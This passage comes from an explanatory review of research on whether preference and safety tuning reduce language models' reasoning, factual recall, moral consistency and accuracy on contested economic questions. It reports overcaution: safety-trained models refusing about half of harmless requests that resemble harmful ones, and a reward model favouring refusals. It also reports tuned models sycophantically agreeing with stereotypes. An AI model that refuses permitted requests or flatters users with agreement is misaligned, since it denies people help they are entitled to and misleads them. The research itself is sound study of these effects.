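|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 71.4 | 81.8 | 82.2 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 70.4 | 81.3 | 72.7 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 69.3 | 80.5 | 65.5 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 59.8 | 47.6 | 57.0 | 54.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 59.9 | 47.9 | 60.7 | 56.9 |
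| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 60.0 | 48.0 | 54.7 | 61.1 |

Qwen's results fit the suspicion that reasoning loses more than factual recall. The largest gap, a fall of 17 points on GSM8K and two on MMLU, comes from λ = 2, a strength at which nobody trained the model. But the trained model, at λ = 1, also lost 9.5 points on GSM8K and one on MMLU. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the standard error of a difference between two scores is about 1.6 points, and chance is not a plausible explanation for the 9.5-point fall.

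Llama's results differ from Qwen's. Llama's GSM8K score rose by 3.6 points at λ = 1 and fell below its starting point only at λ = 2, by an amount that could easily be due to chance. Qwen began with a much higher arithmetic score and so had more to lose, but Zhu and colleagues do not explain the difference. With only one model showing each result, we cannot tell which is typical.

A drop in score can also exaggerate a drop in ability. GSM8K problems take several steps, and one mistake usually makes the final answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 95.2% of the time would solve 82% of four-step problems (0.952⁴), but at 92.3% per step it would solve only 73%. A loss of about three points per step would therefore account for almost all of Qwen's drop. Errors don't compound this way on a question that depends on one remembered fact. Guessing also earns 25% on MMLU's four-option questions,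 but correcting for that only raises Qwen's one-point loss to 1.4 points.

So a small, general loss of reliability could look like damage to reasoning in particular. The distinction hardly matters to a user, since the longer argument fails either way. It matters a good deal for the critics' explanation, because a general loss of reliability should hurt a four-step argument about fertiliser as much as one about the death penalty.

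These tests measure recall and reasoning only roughly. Zhu and colleagues describe all four as tests of reasoning and conclude that reasoning declines slightly as alignment improves, but MMLU depends heavily on what a model knows. They suggest that TruthfulQA scores rose instead because the preferences reward honesty. A model can score higher on that test just by repeating fewer misconceptions, without knowing any more.

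### What the preference data leave out

In the same study, Zhu and colleagues tested two-turn conversations, which offer a clue about where a tax comes from. The second request depended on the first, and another language model graded the replies. Qwen's second-turn score fell from 7.0 after SFT to 6.7 at λ = 1 and 5.6 at λ = 2, while its first-turn score rose.

In one example, researchers gave the model a puzzle about five coloured cars in a company car park, and it correctly named the secretary. They then asked it to list the car colours in order from last to first. It ranked car colours by general popularity, starting with black, white and silver, instead of using the puzzle. When the researchers added "According to the above passage" to the request, it gave the right order.

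So the model could still do the reasoning, but it no longer treated the earlier text as relevant. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to UltraFeedback containing only single-turn conversations. When they trained the model on the multi-turn SFT data a second time before DPO, its second-turn score was 7.2 before DPO and 7.4 after. This fits the earlier point that the KL term does not directly protect skills missing from the training prompts. Qwen's arithmetic might have suffered for the same reason, but the study did not test that.

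The training method matters as well as the data. When Zhu and colleagues applied DPO to the whole Qwen network instead of the added layer, the second-turn score rose to 7.8. They tested GSM8K only with the added layer, so the arithmetic loss may be peculiar to that method. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had an even larger effect. With β = 0.005, a tenfold increase cut the whole-network model's conversation score from 8.45 to 4.56 and also lowered its win rate on a test of human preferences. The results of a study that tries only one setting may therefore reflect that setting more than the preferences.

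A better test would compare Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 just before and just after DPO, using GSM8K and PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts. The two versions of each model share the same pretraining and SFT. The final versions would not be suitable as the "after" model because the later RLVR stage directly rewards correct mathematics.

### Shorter reasoning

Fine-tuning can also lower a reasoning score by making the model write less. Zhu and colleagues showed this with a 7-billion-parameter model that normally thinks at length before it answers. This time they used SFT to train an added layer on short solutions to mathematics problems. On MATH-500, a set of fairly hard problems, the model's average output fell from 3,667 tokens to 440, and its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 70.4%. On the much harder 2024 AIME competition, output fell from 10,576 tokens to 619 and accuracy from 51.7% to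 11.3%. A slightly negative λ, which pushes the model away from the short style, raised accuracy on both tests a little above the starting point.

The loss came from the model learning to skip writing out its reasoning, not from neglect of mathematics, since every example in that training set was mathematical. Preference-based fine-tuning could teach the same habit if raters like brief answers, or the opposite if length impresses them. Skipping the reasoning would hurt recall too, since writing out thoughts first also helps models retrieve facts, but these results suggest that the damage grows with the number of steps a problem needs.

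### The safety tax on reasoning models

Research on models that reason at length before answering has focused on a version of the alignment tax called the safety tax. Huang and colleagues showed in 2025 that training such models to refuse harmful requests can make them worse at ordinary reasoning. Much of this research uses SFT on example refusals rather than preference data, so it is evidence about whether training for good behaviour can weaken reasoning, but only indirect evidence about whether preference-based training does.

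In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a small reasoning model, on each of three sets of about 1,000 safety examples and measured the safety tax. The examples in DirectRefusal, from Huang and colleagues, pair a short, fixed line of reasoning with a refusal. Those in STAR-1 contain reasoning based on written policies, and those in R1-ACT contain step-by-step assessments of the harm in a request.

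In the table, "rewritten" means the starting model had first put the safety examples into its own words. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU covering 14 disciplines. The last column gives the average share of safe responses to harmful requests.

| Training data | GPQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 38.3 |
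| DirectRefusal | 25.8 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 37.9 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 31.3 | 54.3 | 66.3 | 11.0 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 34.8 | 64.4 | 69.7 | 7.6 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 24.7 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 4.3 | 98.4 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 31.3 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 18.9 | 98.4 |

Scores fell sharply on tests of both mathematics and knowledge. With STAR-1, the model lost about a third of its MATH-500 score and more than 60% of its MMLU-Pro score. Neither test measures recall alone, but the losses were clearly not confined to mathematics.

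The lowest scores probably reflect refusals and other unusable answers rather than lost ability, since a model that refuses a question loses the mark even if it could have answered correctly. MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options, so guessing at random would score about 10%. After R1-ACT the model scored 4.3%, which suggests that it often gave no usable answer. Xie and colleagues also found that the models trained on DirectRefusal or STAR-1 kept repeating phrases from the safety data, such as "I should not answer this question". They say this repetition explains why one such model's answers to mathematics problems shared so few words with its earlier ones.

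Xie and colleagues think the tax arises because other models or human labellers wrote the safety examples in a style unlike the model's own. Two experiments with DirectRefusal support this. In the first, they increased the number of training examples from 100 to 600, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the model's answers drifted from its original ones. In the second, they kept the number at 600 and varied how many the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten.

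The correlation in the first experiment is partly circular. The researchers measured drift by comparing a model's answers to MATH-500 problems before and after safety training. The starting model got most of those problems right, so a version that gets them wrong will almost inevitably give different answers. The second experiment is better evidence because it changed the training data and measured the effect on accuracy. But rewriting the examples may also have changed their length or made the fixed refusal phrases less uniform, and either change might explain some of the benefit. The two experiments also appear to share a condition, 600 unrewritten examples, but their results for it are 16.4% and 29.0%, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

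If the explanation is right, online preference training, which uses the model's own answers, should harm its reasoning less than DPO on answers from other models. Xie and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, and the prediction remains open.

Safety training does not always reduce a model's abilities. With a lighter training method that adjusts a small number of added weights, the rewritten DirectRefusal examples raised safe responses to 98.7%, and average accuracy on the four ability tests rose from 57.8% to 59.2%. Ten unmodified DirectRefusal examples were enough to raise safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%, but the resulting model also refused about half of a set of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

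### Knowledge and reasoning under safety training

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider comparison of several earlier safety methods, applied to reasoning models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and tested each time on mathematics, programming and knowledge. STAR-1 uses SFT, while TARS, Alpha-Align, PPO and GRPO use reinforcement learning. In the PPO and GRPO runs, the only reward was for giving a safe response. These runs are closer to preference training than SFT on refusals is, because the model learns from a judgement of its own answers.

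Averaging the published changes over those five methods and three sizes, which makes fifteen trained models, gives the following.

| Test | Subject | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | −4.4 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | −1.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | −3.1 |
| HumanEval | Programming | −1.9 |
| MMLU | Knowledge | −3.0 |

Scores fell by an average of 2.8 points on the four reasoning tests and 3.0 on the knowledge test. Much of the fall in knowledge comes from a single run, in which Alpha-Align lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's MMLU score by 16.6 points. Without that run, the average falls are 2.5 points for reasoning and 2.0 for knowledge, still a small difference. The largest average fall was on AIME, but it amounts to little more than one question because the test has only 30.

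Individual safety-training runs differ in whether they hurt reasoning or factual recall more, so one run alone can be misleading. At 14 billion parameters, PPO raised the score on MMLU, which tests knowledge, by 1.9 points and lowered the score on LiveCodeBench, which tests reasoning, by 4.8. GRPO, with the same kind of reward, lowered MMLU by 3.1 points and LiveCodeBench by only 0.6.

Sun and colleagues also propose a remedy. At each training step they calculate two gradients, one for safety (*g*_s) and one for reasoning (*g*_r). A gradient is a list of small adjustments to the weights, and they treat each one as the direction that improves its goal. If the two directions conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety update:

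$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is negative when the two directions conflict. Suppose a toy network has two weights, and the change (−1, 2) would improve safety while (1, 0) would improve reasoning. The inner product is −1, so the formula adds (1, 0) to the safety update. The result is (0, 2), so the model still learns the part of the safety update that does not conflict with reasoning.

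Sun and colleagues claim that this "effectively" eliminates the safety tax. For their 7-billion-parameter model, the average over the five tests fell by only 0.7 points, from 65.5 to 64.8, but LiveCodeBench dropped from 39.8% to 33.7%. For the 14-billion-parameter model, three of the four reasoning scores rose and MMLU fell from 67.7% to 64.6%.

The mathematical guarantee is narrower than the claim because it holds only to a first approximation, for small steps, and covers only the reasoning goal that the researchers include in training. Their examples came from mathematics, programming and a general collection of questions with checkable answers. Reasoning about abortion or the death penalty might benefit from its overlap with these tasks, but the method doesn't directly protect it. A developer who used such a method could therefore see good mathematics scores and miss a loss in reasoning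 on disputed subjects.

### Does recall stay intact?

Researchers have long worried that tuning also harms factual recall, which the critics' claim assumes it leaves alone. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies as evidence that post-training reduces factual recall. One of them, by Gekhman and colleagues, examines whether fine-tuning on new knowledge encourages hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. The worry is that a model trained to imitate answers containing facts it never acquired may learn to state things as fact whether or not it has acquired them.

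That danger arises mainly in SFT, where someone else writes the answers. Preference training could reduce it if raters check facts and penalise invented ones, or make it worse if raters cannot check facts and reward whichever answer sounds more certain.

Zhang and colleagues found that recall can improve. They compared eight pairs of released models, each an ordinary chat model and a reasoning model from the same family. On MedConceptsQA, where models match medical codes to their descriptions, all eight reasoning models did better than their partners, by 6 to 27 points. For example, the chat model DeepSeek-V3 got 54.1% right when it had to answer directly, and its partner DeepSeek-R1 got 77.8%. On PopQA, the reasoning models' advantage ranged from almost nothing to 13 points.

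Much of the gap closed when the researchers instructed the models to recall related information step by step. Code 57.95, for example, stands for replacing a urinary catheter. A model can reach this answer by first recalling which chapter of the coding system covers such procedures, and then what the codes around 57 have in common. With such instructions, DeepSeek-V3 rose to 71.7% and DeepSeek-R1 to 79.2%. The chat model had evidently stored many facts that it did not produce in a direct answer. This difference between what a model stores and what it produces also matters for whether tuning destroys an ability or hides it.

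A comparison within the Qwen2.5-32B family suggests that ordinary post-training need not lower recall scores either. Asked directly, the base model got 22.1% of the medical codes right, about what guessing would score on a four-option test, and the chat version got 37.9%. The search instructions raised these scores to 40.4% and 46.9%. Because they narrowed the gap, some of the chat version's advantage may come from answering questions more effectively. Using the base model's direct answers as the baseline would therefore overstate how much knowledge the model gained from post-training.

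Released models differ in many aspects of their training, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on two Qwen3 chat models. They trained the models on facts that the models had probably never seen. Each fact linked two things that never appeared together in a large collection of text, and the models had failed to produce it in three attempts. They then tested the models on facts that linked things that often appeared together, but that the models had also failed to produce. The training and test facts covered different kinds of relation, so the models could not answer the test questions by reusing what they had learned about one kind, such as birthplaces.

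Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised recall of the test facts from zero to 10.1% in the smaller model and 7.1% in the larger one. SFT on the same training facts reached 1.0% and 0.6%. A few correct answers on a fourth attempt might be luck, but the SFT models were tested on the same facts, so luck cannot explain the difference.

Most of the gain depended on training the model on its own newly written answers. The smaller model recalled 2.4% of the test facts after training once on correct answers it had written beforehand, compared with 9.6% when it wrote new answers throughout training and kept the correct ones. Penalising the wrong answers as well added almost nothing.

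This is good evidence that reinforcement learning does not inherently damage recall, but much weaker evidence about preference training. The experiment rewarded correctness, and a rater who cannot tell a right answer about an obscure person from a wrong one would not supply the same signal. The experiment also could not detect forgetting, because the models scored zero on the test facts before training. A test of whether preference training harms recall would have to track facts that the model could recall before training.

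The reasoning models' advantage also depended on how much searching a question required. In one test, a model had to name the nearest category that two patent codes share, and the researchers scored the path it took through the classification. When each code was a single step from the shared category, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.865 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, scored 0.725. R1 was ahead from four steps in total, and at six its lead was 0.107. Each level had 20 questions, so the exact point where R1 overtakes V3 is uncertain. Still, a tester could reach opposite conclusions about recall from the same two models, depending on whether the questions asked for facts one step away or several.

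## Do tuned models reason worse about moral questions?

Finished chatbots can reverse their advice on a moral question when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. A comparison between versions of one model suggests that chatbot training introduced this fault. The comparison does not show that preference-based fine-tuning was responsible, or that the model reasons worse about morality than about anything else. In the one experiment that tested models just before and just after the preference stage, the models condemned more wrong acts afterwards, but a model could do well on that test without judging better.

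### Inconsistency and disagreement

A tester can check whether a model's moral opinions are consistent even without being able to mark them right or wrong. Suppose a nurse learns that a colleague has falsified records, and she must either report him or keep quiet. The tester describes the case to a model and asks, "In her place, would you report him?" In a separate conversation, the tester asks, "In her place, would you keep quiet?" Exactly one answer should be "yes", so a model that answers "no" both times has contradicted itself. A utilitarian and a believer in absolute duties would both call this a mistake.

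By contrast, a model that always advises keeping quiet gives consistent answers. Many people would think the advice wrong, but they would be disagreeing with the values or the view of the risks behind it.

The test works only if the two questions are exact opposites. "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" are not, because someone with no view can answer "no" to both.

Models also answer differently from one attempt to the next, so a tester has to compare probabilities. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gives a simple way to separate a model's view from its attachment to a word. Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model chooses to report when "yes" means reporting, and *p*₋ the probability that it chooses to report when "no" means reporting. Then

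$$z=p_+ + p_- -1,\qquad b=p_+-p_-$$

In this table, *z* is the model's view, from −1 (always against reporting) to +1 (always for it), and *b* is the pull of the word, which is towards "no" when *b* is negative. The models are invented.

| Model | Reports when "yes" means reporting | Reports when "no" means reporting | View (*z*) | Pull (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently in favour | 95% | 95% | +0.90 | 0 |
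| Attached to "no" | 30% | 80% | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The random model has no bias towards either word, but it isn't reasoning at all, so low bias doesn't prove good reasoning. This matters when comparing a tuned model with a base model.

### A preference for "no" and for doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared chatbots with people in three studies and used a fourth to look for the source of the differences. In Study 1, they gave 22 scenarios to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1. Nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought, and 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide (Dolan, 2025, *New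 research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The moral dilemmas required a choice between cost-benefit reasoning and following a moral rule.

The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. In the moral dilemmas, they usually endorsed inaction, and more often than people did. Psychologists call this omission bias, a preference for harm caused by omissions over harm caused by acts (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020, *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions*). Their study replicated a classic demonstration of the bias with 313 people, so the models exaggerated a human tendency.

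Study 2, with 474 people, tested whether answers stayed the same across logically equivalent wordings of the same dilemmas. The preference for inaction appeared again. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice depended on which option the question named. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception.

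In Study 3, Cheung and colleagues gave 491 people and the models everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. Both biases appeared again. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that wording made an average difference of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. The models were thus about two to seven times as sensitive to the wording as people were.

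The preference for inaction was also large. According to 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. A test that included only cases where altruism meant doing nothing would have made the models look almost perfectly altruistic.

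The bias towards "no" is a reasoning failure by the nurse test, but the preference for inaction may not be. Someone who believes that causing harm is worse than allowing it has a principled reason to hesitate to act. An adviser who has read three sentences about a stranger's job might also reasonably be slow to recommend quitting. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people rely on cognitive biases successfully in many circumstances, and that one way to judge a bias is therefore by how well it works in practice.

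However, respect for moral rules doesn't fully explain the models' preference, because Dolan reports that the preference appeared whether or not the action would have broken a moral rule. General caution is a better explanation, but it would have to be strong to account for a difference as large as 50% against 99%. Anyone defending the models' advice would need to explain why acting is so much riskier in these everyday cases.

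### Where the biases came from

In Study 4, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One was only pretrained. Another was the chatbot version, which Meta made with repeated rounds of SFT and DPO. The third was Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. Dolan reports strong omission and yes–no biases in the chatbot version and neither bias in the other two, but gives no figures for the size of the difference.

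This is the most direct evidence that chatbot training makes moral answers less consistent. It counts against the hypothesis that the fault came from human text, since the base model was trained on that text and did not show the fault. Centaur, a useful control, shows that fine-tuning does not always produce the biases.

Maier told Dolan that efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour had "induced" the biases. The paper's abstract concludes more cautiously that the biases "likely arise from fine-tuning models for chatbot applications". The abstract's claim is better supported, partly because the chatbot had been through all of post-training and the base model through none of it. SFT could have produced the biases before preference tuning began, and Study 4 did not test the model between those two stages.

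The base model may also have appeared unbiased because its answers were noisy. A base model may barely recognize that a dilemma followed by a question calls for a considered "yes" or "no". If it answered nearly at random, it would resemble the last model in the table above, and chatbot training would have given it views and a bias at the same time. This objection applies less to Centaur, because training it to predict people's choices should have made its answers less random. But people have only a small yes–no bias, so that training might also have kept Centaur from developing a larger one.

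Training a model to refuse requests is a plausible cause of the bias towards "no". When a user asks "Should I do this?" about something risky, "no" is usually the safe reply, and a model might learn to favour the word even when the question is worded so that "no" means going ahead. Revel and colleagues found that a reward model favoured refusals, which fits this explanation. But SFT on example refusals could also produce the bias, so the explanation, even if correct, does not show which training stage is responsible.

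The four studies also do not show that the fault is specific to moral questions. All their questions were moral dilemmas or collective action problems, with no matching set on non-moral choices, such as which of two fertilisers to buy. If the chatbot had to choose one fertiliser and also answered "no" to both "Should I buy the first?" and "Should I buy the second?", the fault would be general.

### Judging badly or answering badly

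A model may answer "no" because of its judgement, because it favours the word "no", or because of where that option appears in the prompt. The usual test cannot separate these causes. Huang separated them by reversing the question, reversing the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, in every combination. The experiment collected about 1.35 million answers to 20 moral dilemmas from ten recent Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

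Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking switched off had the largest bias, −0.91 towards "no" on a scale where −1 is the maximum. The word itself accounted for −0.70 and the position of the option for −0.21. When Huang used neutral labels, the model had no measurable preference for accepting or rejecting a proposal. Switching on extended thinking moved the overall bias 0.70 closer to zero. So this model's contradictions came mostly from how it gave its answer, and much less from changes in how it judged the dilemma.

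OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite problem. On the ordinary yes–no test, with no reasoning requested, its bias was only −0.08, which could easily be chance. Neutral labels revealed a preference of +0.42 for the affirmative verdict, so the model tended to endorse whichever proposition the question put forward. The preference fell to +0.22 at the highest reasoning setting Huang tried.

The answer format also affected models' responses in other studies. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a bias towards answering "no", whether that word expressed agreement or disagreement. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that even relabelling the options could change a model's choice.

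Huang then let models state a decision in their own words instead of picking from options, and had a different model record each decision. The models committed to one course of action in about 97.5% of the 23,035 answers. Their decisions also agreed well with ratings the same models had given on numerical scales, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Evidently, these models have fairly stable views on the dilemmas, and a forced "yes" or "no" distorts those views.

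If the same is true of the chatbot in Study 4, its training affected how it reports a moral judgement more than how it forms one, which would be closer to suppression than to impairment. Huang did not compare any model with an earlier version of itself, so applying the finding to that chatbot is a guess. A stable view can also rest on poor reasoning. A user who asks a yes-or-no question and follows the answer gets unreliable advice whether the cause is suppression or impairment.

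### Helpfulness training against coding training

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) make a more dramatic claim in *Helpfulness Hurts*. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had been further trained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. They then trained separate copies on either general questions and answers (the "helpfulness" data) or programming tasks. The SFT runs used 5,000 examples, and the reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with 1,500 prompts and a reward model that scored the answers.

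They tested the results on two benchmarks. MORU (Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty) presents morally uncertain situations in English, Malay and Hindi, and ANIMA concerns the treatment of animals. Another language model graded the answers in both, and the scores are percentages.

| Version | MORU, English | MORU, all three languages | ANIMA, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.0 | Not tested | 60.2 |
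| Helpfulness SFT | 46.4 | 52.3 | 35.7 |
| Coding SFT | 71.9 | 51.2 | 65.2 |
| Helpfulness GRPO | Not tested | 28.0 | 15.4 |
| Coding GRPO | Not tested | 25.9 | 30.3 |

On the English moral-reasoning questions, the model scored 46.4% after helpfulness SFT and 71.9% after coding SFT. This gap is not evidence about preference-based fine-tuning, because neither version was trained on preference judgements. Compared with the starting model, helpfulness SFT lowered the score by 11.6 points and coding SFT raised it by 13.9, so more than half of the 25.5-point gap is due to coding SFT's improvement.

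The gap may not be real. It disappeared in the average across all three languages, which Seawell and colleagues attribute mainly to Hindi. The coding model replied in Hindi more often than the helpfulness model did, and both models' Hindi answers received lower grades. But the gap also nearly vanished on the English questions, where the language of the reply can't explain it. The coding model led by only 2.8 points in English and trailed by 5.3 in Hindi and 0.8 in Malay, which averages to the 1.1-point deficit in the table. If it had led by 25.5 points in English, as in the other English result, it would have finished about 6.5 points ahead overall. Seawell and colleagues do not reconcile the two English results.

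It is also unclear how far MORU measures reasoning rather than values. Some of its 16 criteria, such as openness about trade-offs, concern the quality of an argument. Others, such as minimising harm and taking precautions towards unfamiliar kinds of being, concern what the model values. In one question, a user proposes giving an AI ethics system a veto over research, and the criteria include respect for human autonomy. A good argument for the veto might lose marks on that criterion that a poor argument against it would keep.

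The grading of reasoning was not strict either. One question described drilling that would kill 10,000 microbes on a moon of Jupiter and asked how much it matters that billions more live there. The coding model said that causing harm is unethical even for the sake of science, that concern for individual harm must not override science, and that losing a few is easier to accept when the population is massive. These statements are in tension, but the answer scored 100%.

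The helpfulness model's answer to the same question was barely coherent and ended by referring the user to a "bio-division". In a small sample, about a tenth of its answers contained garbled text, compared with none from the starting model or the coding model. Its score on ANIMA's control questions also fell, from 56% to 22%. Seawell and colleagues acknowledge that this might reflect a broad loss of ability, and that their helpfulness data contain errors and poorly written answers. Poor training examples would be enough to explain much of the decline.

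The GRPO versions are more relevant because people's preferences shaped both reward models. The helpfulness version lost about three-quarters of the starting model's score on the animal questions, and the coding version lost about half without any training on moral subjects. On MORU, they scored within about two points of each other, with the helpfulness version slightly ahead. These results look more like general damage from a short and possibly rough course of reinforcement learning than the effect of penalizing unwelcome moral conclusions. But the cause is uncertain because there was no test on neutral material and the two versions used different reward models.

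Seawell and colleagues may have started from a model that was already tuned, although they call it a base model. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), by two of the same researchers, describes similar compassion training that began with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chatbot version. If Seawell and colleagues also began with that version, their starting model had already been through preference training, and the study contains no untuned model.

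### Before and after the preference stage

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) tested four older and fairly small models at each stage of training: three from the Pythia family, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. They first trained each model with SFT on the preferred answers in about 100,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons. From each resulting model, they trained one version with RLHF, using the PPO algorithm, and another with DPO.

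In the ethics test, each model read 983 short descriptions of wrong acts and answered whether each act was against human morality. The share of acts for which the models wrongly answered "no" fell, on average, from 56.8% before any tuning to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. SFT produced some of the improvement, and the preference stage added more. On its face, preference training made the models better at moral judgement.

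However, every act on the list was wrong, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would get a perfect score. Even non-committal answers would raise its score, because only "no" counted as an error. This is a serious worry because the same models became readier to say "yes" in another of Li and colleagues' tests, which asked whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotypes about groups of people. The share of "yes" answers rose from less than 40% to more than 80%, mostly during SFT. The researchers attribute that rise to sycophancy. A model that has become readier to agree with stereotypes will probably also say "yes" when asked whether an act is wrong.

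Including harmless acts would have shown whether training improved the model's judgement. If a model condemns more wrong acts after training but no more harmless ones, its judgement has improved, whereas if it condemns more of both, it may only have become more likely to condemn acts in general.

In at least one example in the training data, the preferred answer contains less reasoning than the rejected one. A user asks whether it would be better to rob a convenience store in the morning or at night. In the preferred answer, the assistant claims to know nothing about the subject, while in the rejected one it considers security cameras and how many people are around. Most people would endorse that preference, because the reasoning would help a thief. But training on it rewards the model for not thinking a question through, and a model could learn to do the same with moral questions that deserve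 an answer.

Li and colleagues also measured truthfulness, using the 817 multiple-choice questions in TruthfulQA. Accuracy fell by 25% on average across the four models and both methods, and SFT caused most of the fall. The 25% is presumably a relative change, like their 31% improvement in ethics, because they describe the fall elsewhere as slight. Zhu and colleagues' models improved on TruthfulQA after DPO with different preference data, so preference training does not always reduce accuracy on this test.

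Of the training comparisons, only this one comes close to measuring recall and moral judgement in the same models. Cheung and colleagues tested moral and collective action dilemmas, and Seawell and colleagues tested moral benchmarks. In this comparison, moral scores rose and factual scores fell, which is the opposite of what the critics claim, although TruthfulQA is an imperfect test of recall.

The direction of the bias also differs between the experiments. Llama 3.1's chatbot training seems to have produced a preference for "no", and SFT on Anthropic's comparisons a preference for "yes". A decline in moral reasoning alone would not obviously produce either preference. Learned answering habits explain both more easily, and they could distort answers on neutral subjects just as much.

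## Do tuned models reason worse about politically contested questions?

Tuned models predict the results of economic studies less accurately when supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. They also tend to be more accurate when the published result is the one supporters of intervention would expect. Researchers compared only two of these models with their base versions. Both base versions already had this pro-intervention lean, and it was larger after tuning. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference-based fine-tuning.

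### Predicting contested economic results

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, tested models on economic questions that divide people who trust markets from people who favour intervention. They checked whether the models predict published findings equally well whichever side the findings support. On a higher minimum wage, for example, someone who trusts markets will probably expect employment to fall because hiring costs more, while someone who favours intervention may expect it to hold up because workers have more to spend.

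They took their questions from a benchmark that Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) introduced in *EconCausal*. The benchmark contains 10,490 effects from 2,595 empirical papers published in leading economics or finance journals. Each item names a treatment (such as a rise in the minimum wage), an outcome (such as employment) and the setting of the study. The model chooses one of four results: a significant increase, a significant decrease, no significant effect, or a mixed effect. The right answer is the reported result of the paper's preferred analysis.

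To find the contested effects, Lee and colleagues showed each item to four language models without the result. Each model gave the signs that a pro-government person and a pro-market person would expect. The researchers took a majority vote for each side and called the effect contested if the two votes differed. This gave them 1,056 contested effects, about a tenth of the total. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the classifications and accepted 93.6% and 98.35% of them. However, the labelling prompt included the paper's title, so a model that recognised the paper might have known its result. The researchers told the models to ignore the result, but the models may not have done so.

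The published result matched the pro-government expectation for 507 of the contested effects, the pro-market expectation for 371, and neither for 178. The researchers call the 878 effects whose results matched either expectation the directional subset.

The table shows the average accuracy of 20 tuned models, in percent. The last column is calculated from the other figures and is not in the paper.

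| Models | Not contested | All contested | Result fits pro-government view | Result fits pro-market view | Result fits neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 closed | 74.5 | 60.8 | 72.5 | 64.1 | about 21 |
| 7 open | 63.8 | 51.7 | 66.1 | 51.9 | about 10 |

All 20 models did worse on contested effects, by an average of 13.7 points for the closed models and 12.1 for the open ones.

### Why contested effects are harder

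Much of this difference comes from the 178 effects that matched neither side. If one side expects an increase and the other a decrease, a result that fits neither must be null or mixed, and models are bad at predicting those anyway. Lee and colleagues found that, across the tasks in the original benchmark, models correctly identified 77.6% of increases and 64.0% of decreases, but only 35.2% of mixed effects and 19.2% of null ones.

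Without those 178 effects, average accuracy on contested items would be about 69% for the closed models and 60% for the open ones, only 5.5 and 3.7 points below their accuracy on uncontested items. This calculation overcorrects somewhat because it leaves null and mixed results in the uncontested set. But it suggests that contested effects are hard largely because the evidence on them is often mixed or inconclusive. A null result can also mean that the study was too small to detect an effect, which a model could not work out from a description of the setting.

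The task is also looser than reasoning from premises, because the published result can't be deduced from a description that omits the study's data. On 273 items, the models in the original benchmark study were right 68.0% of the time when given only the treatment and outcome, and 73.6% when also given the economic setting. Most of their score therefore came from priors. Three economists who tried a small sample of the basic prediction questions did worse than the average closed model.

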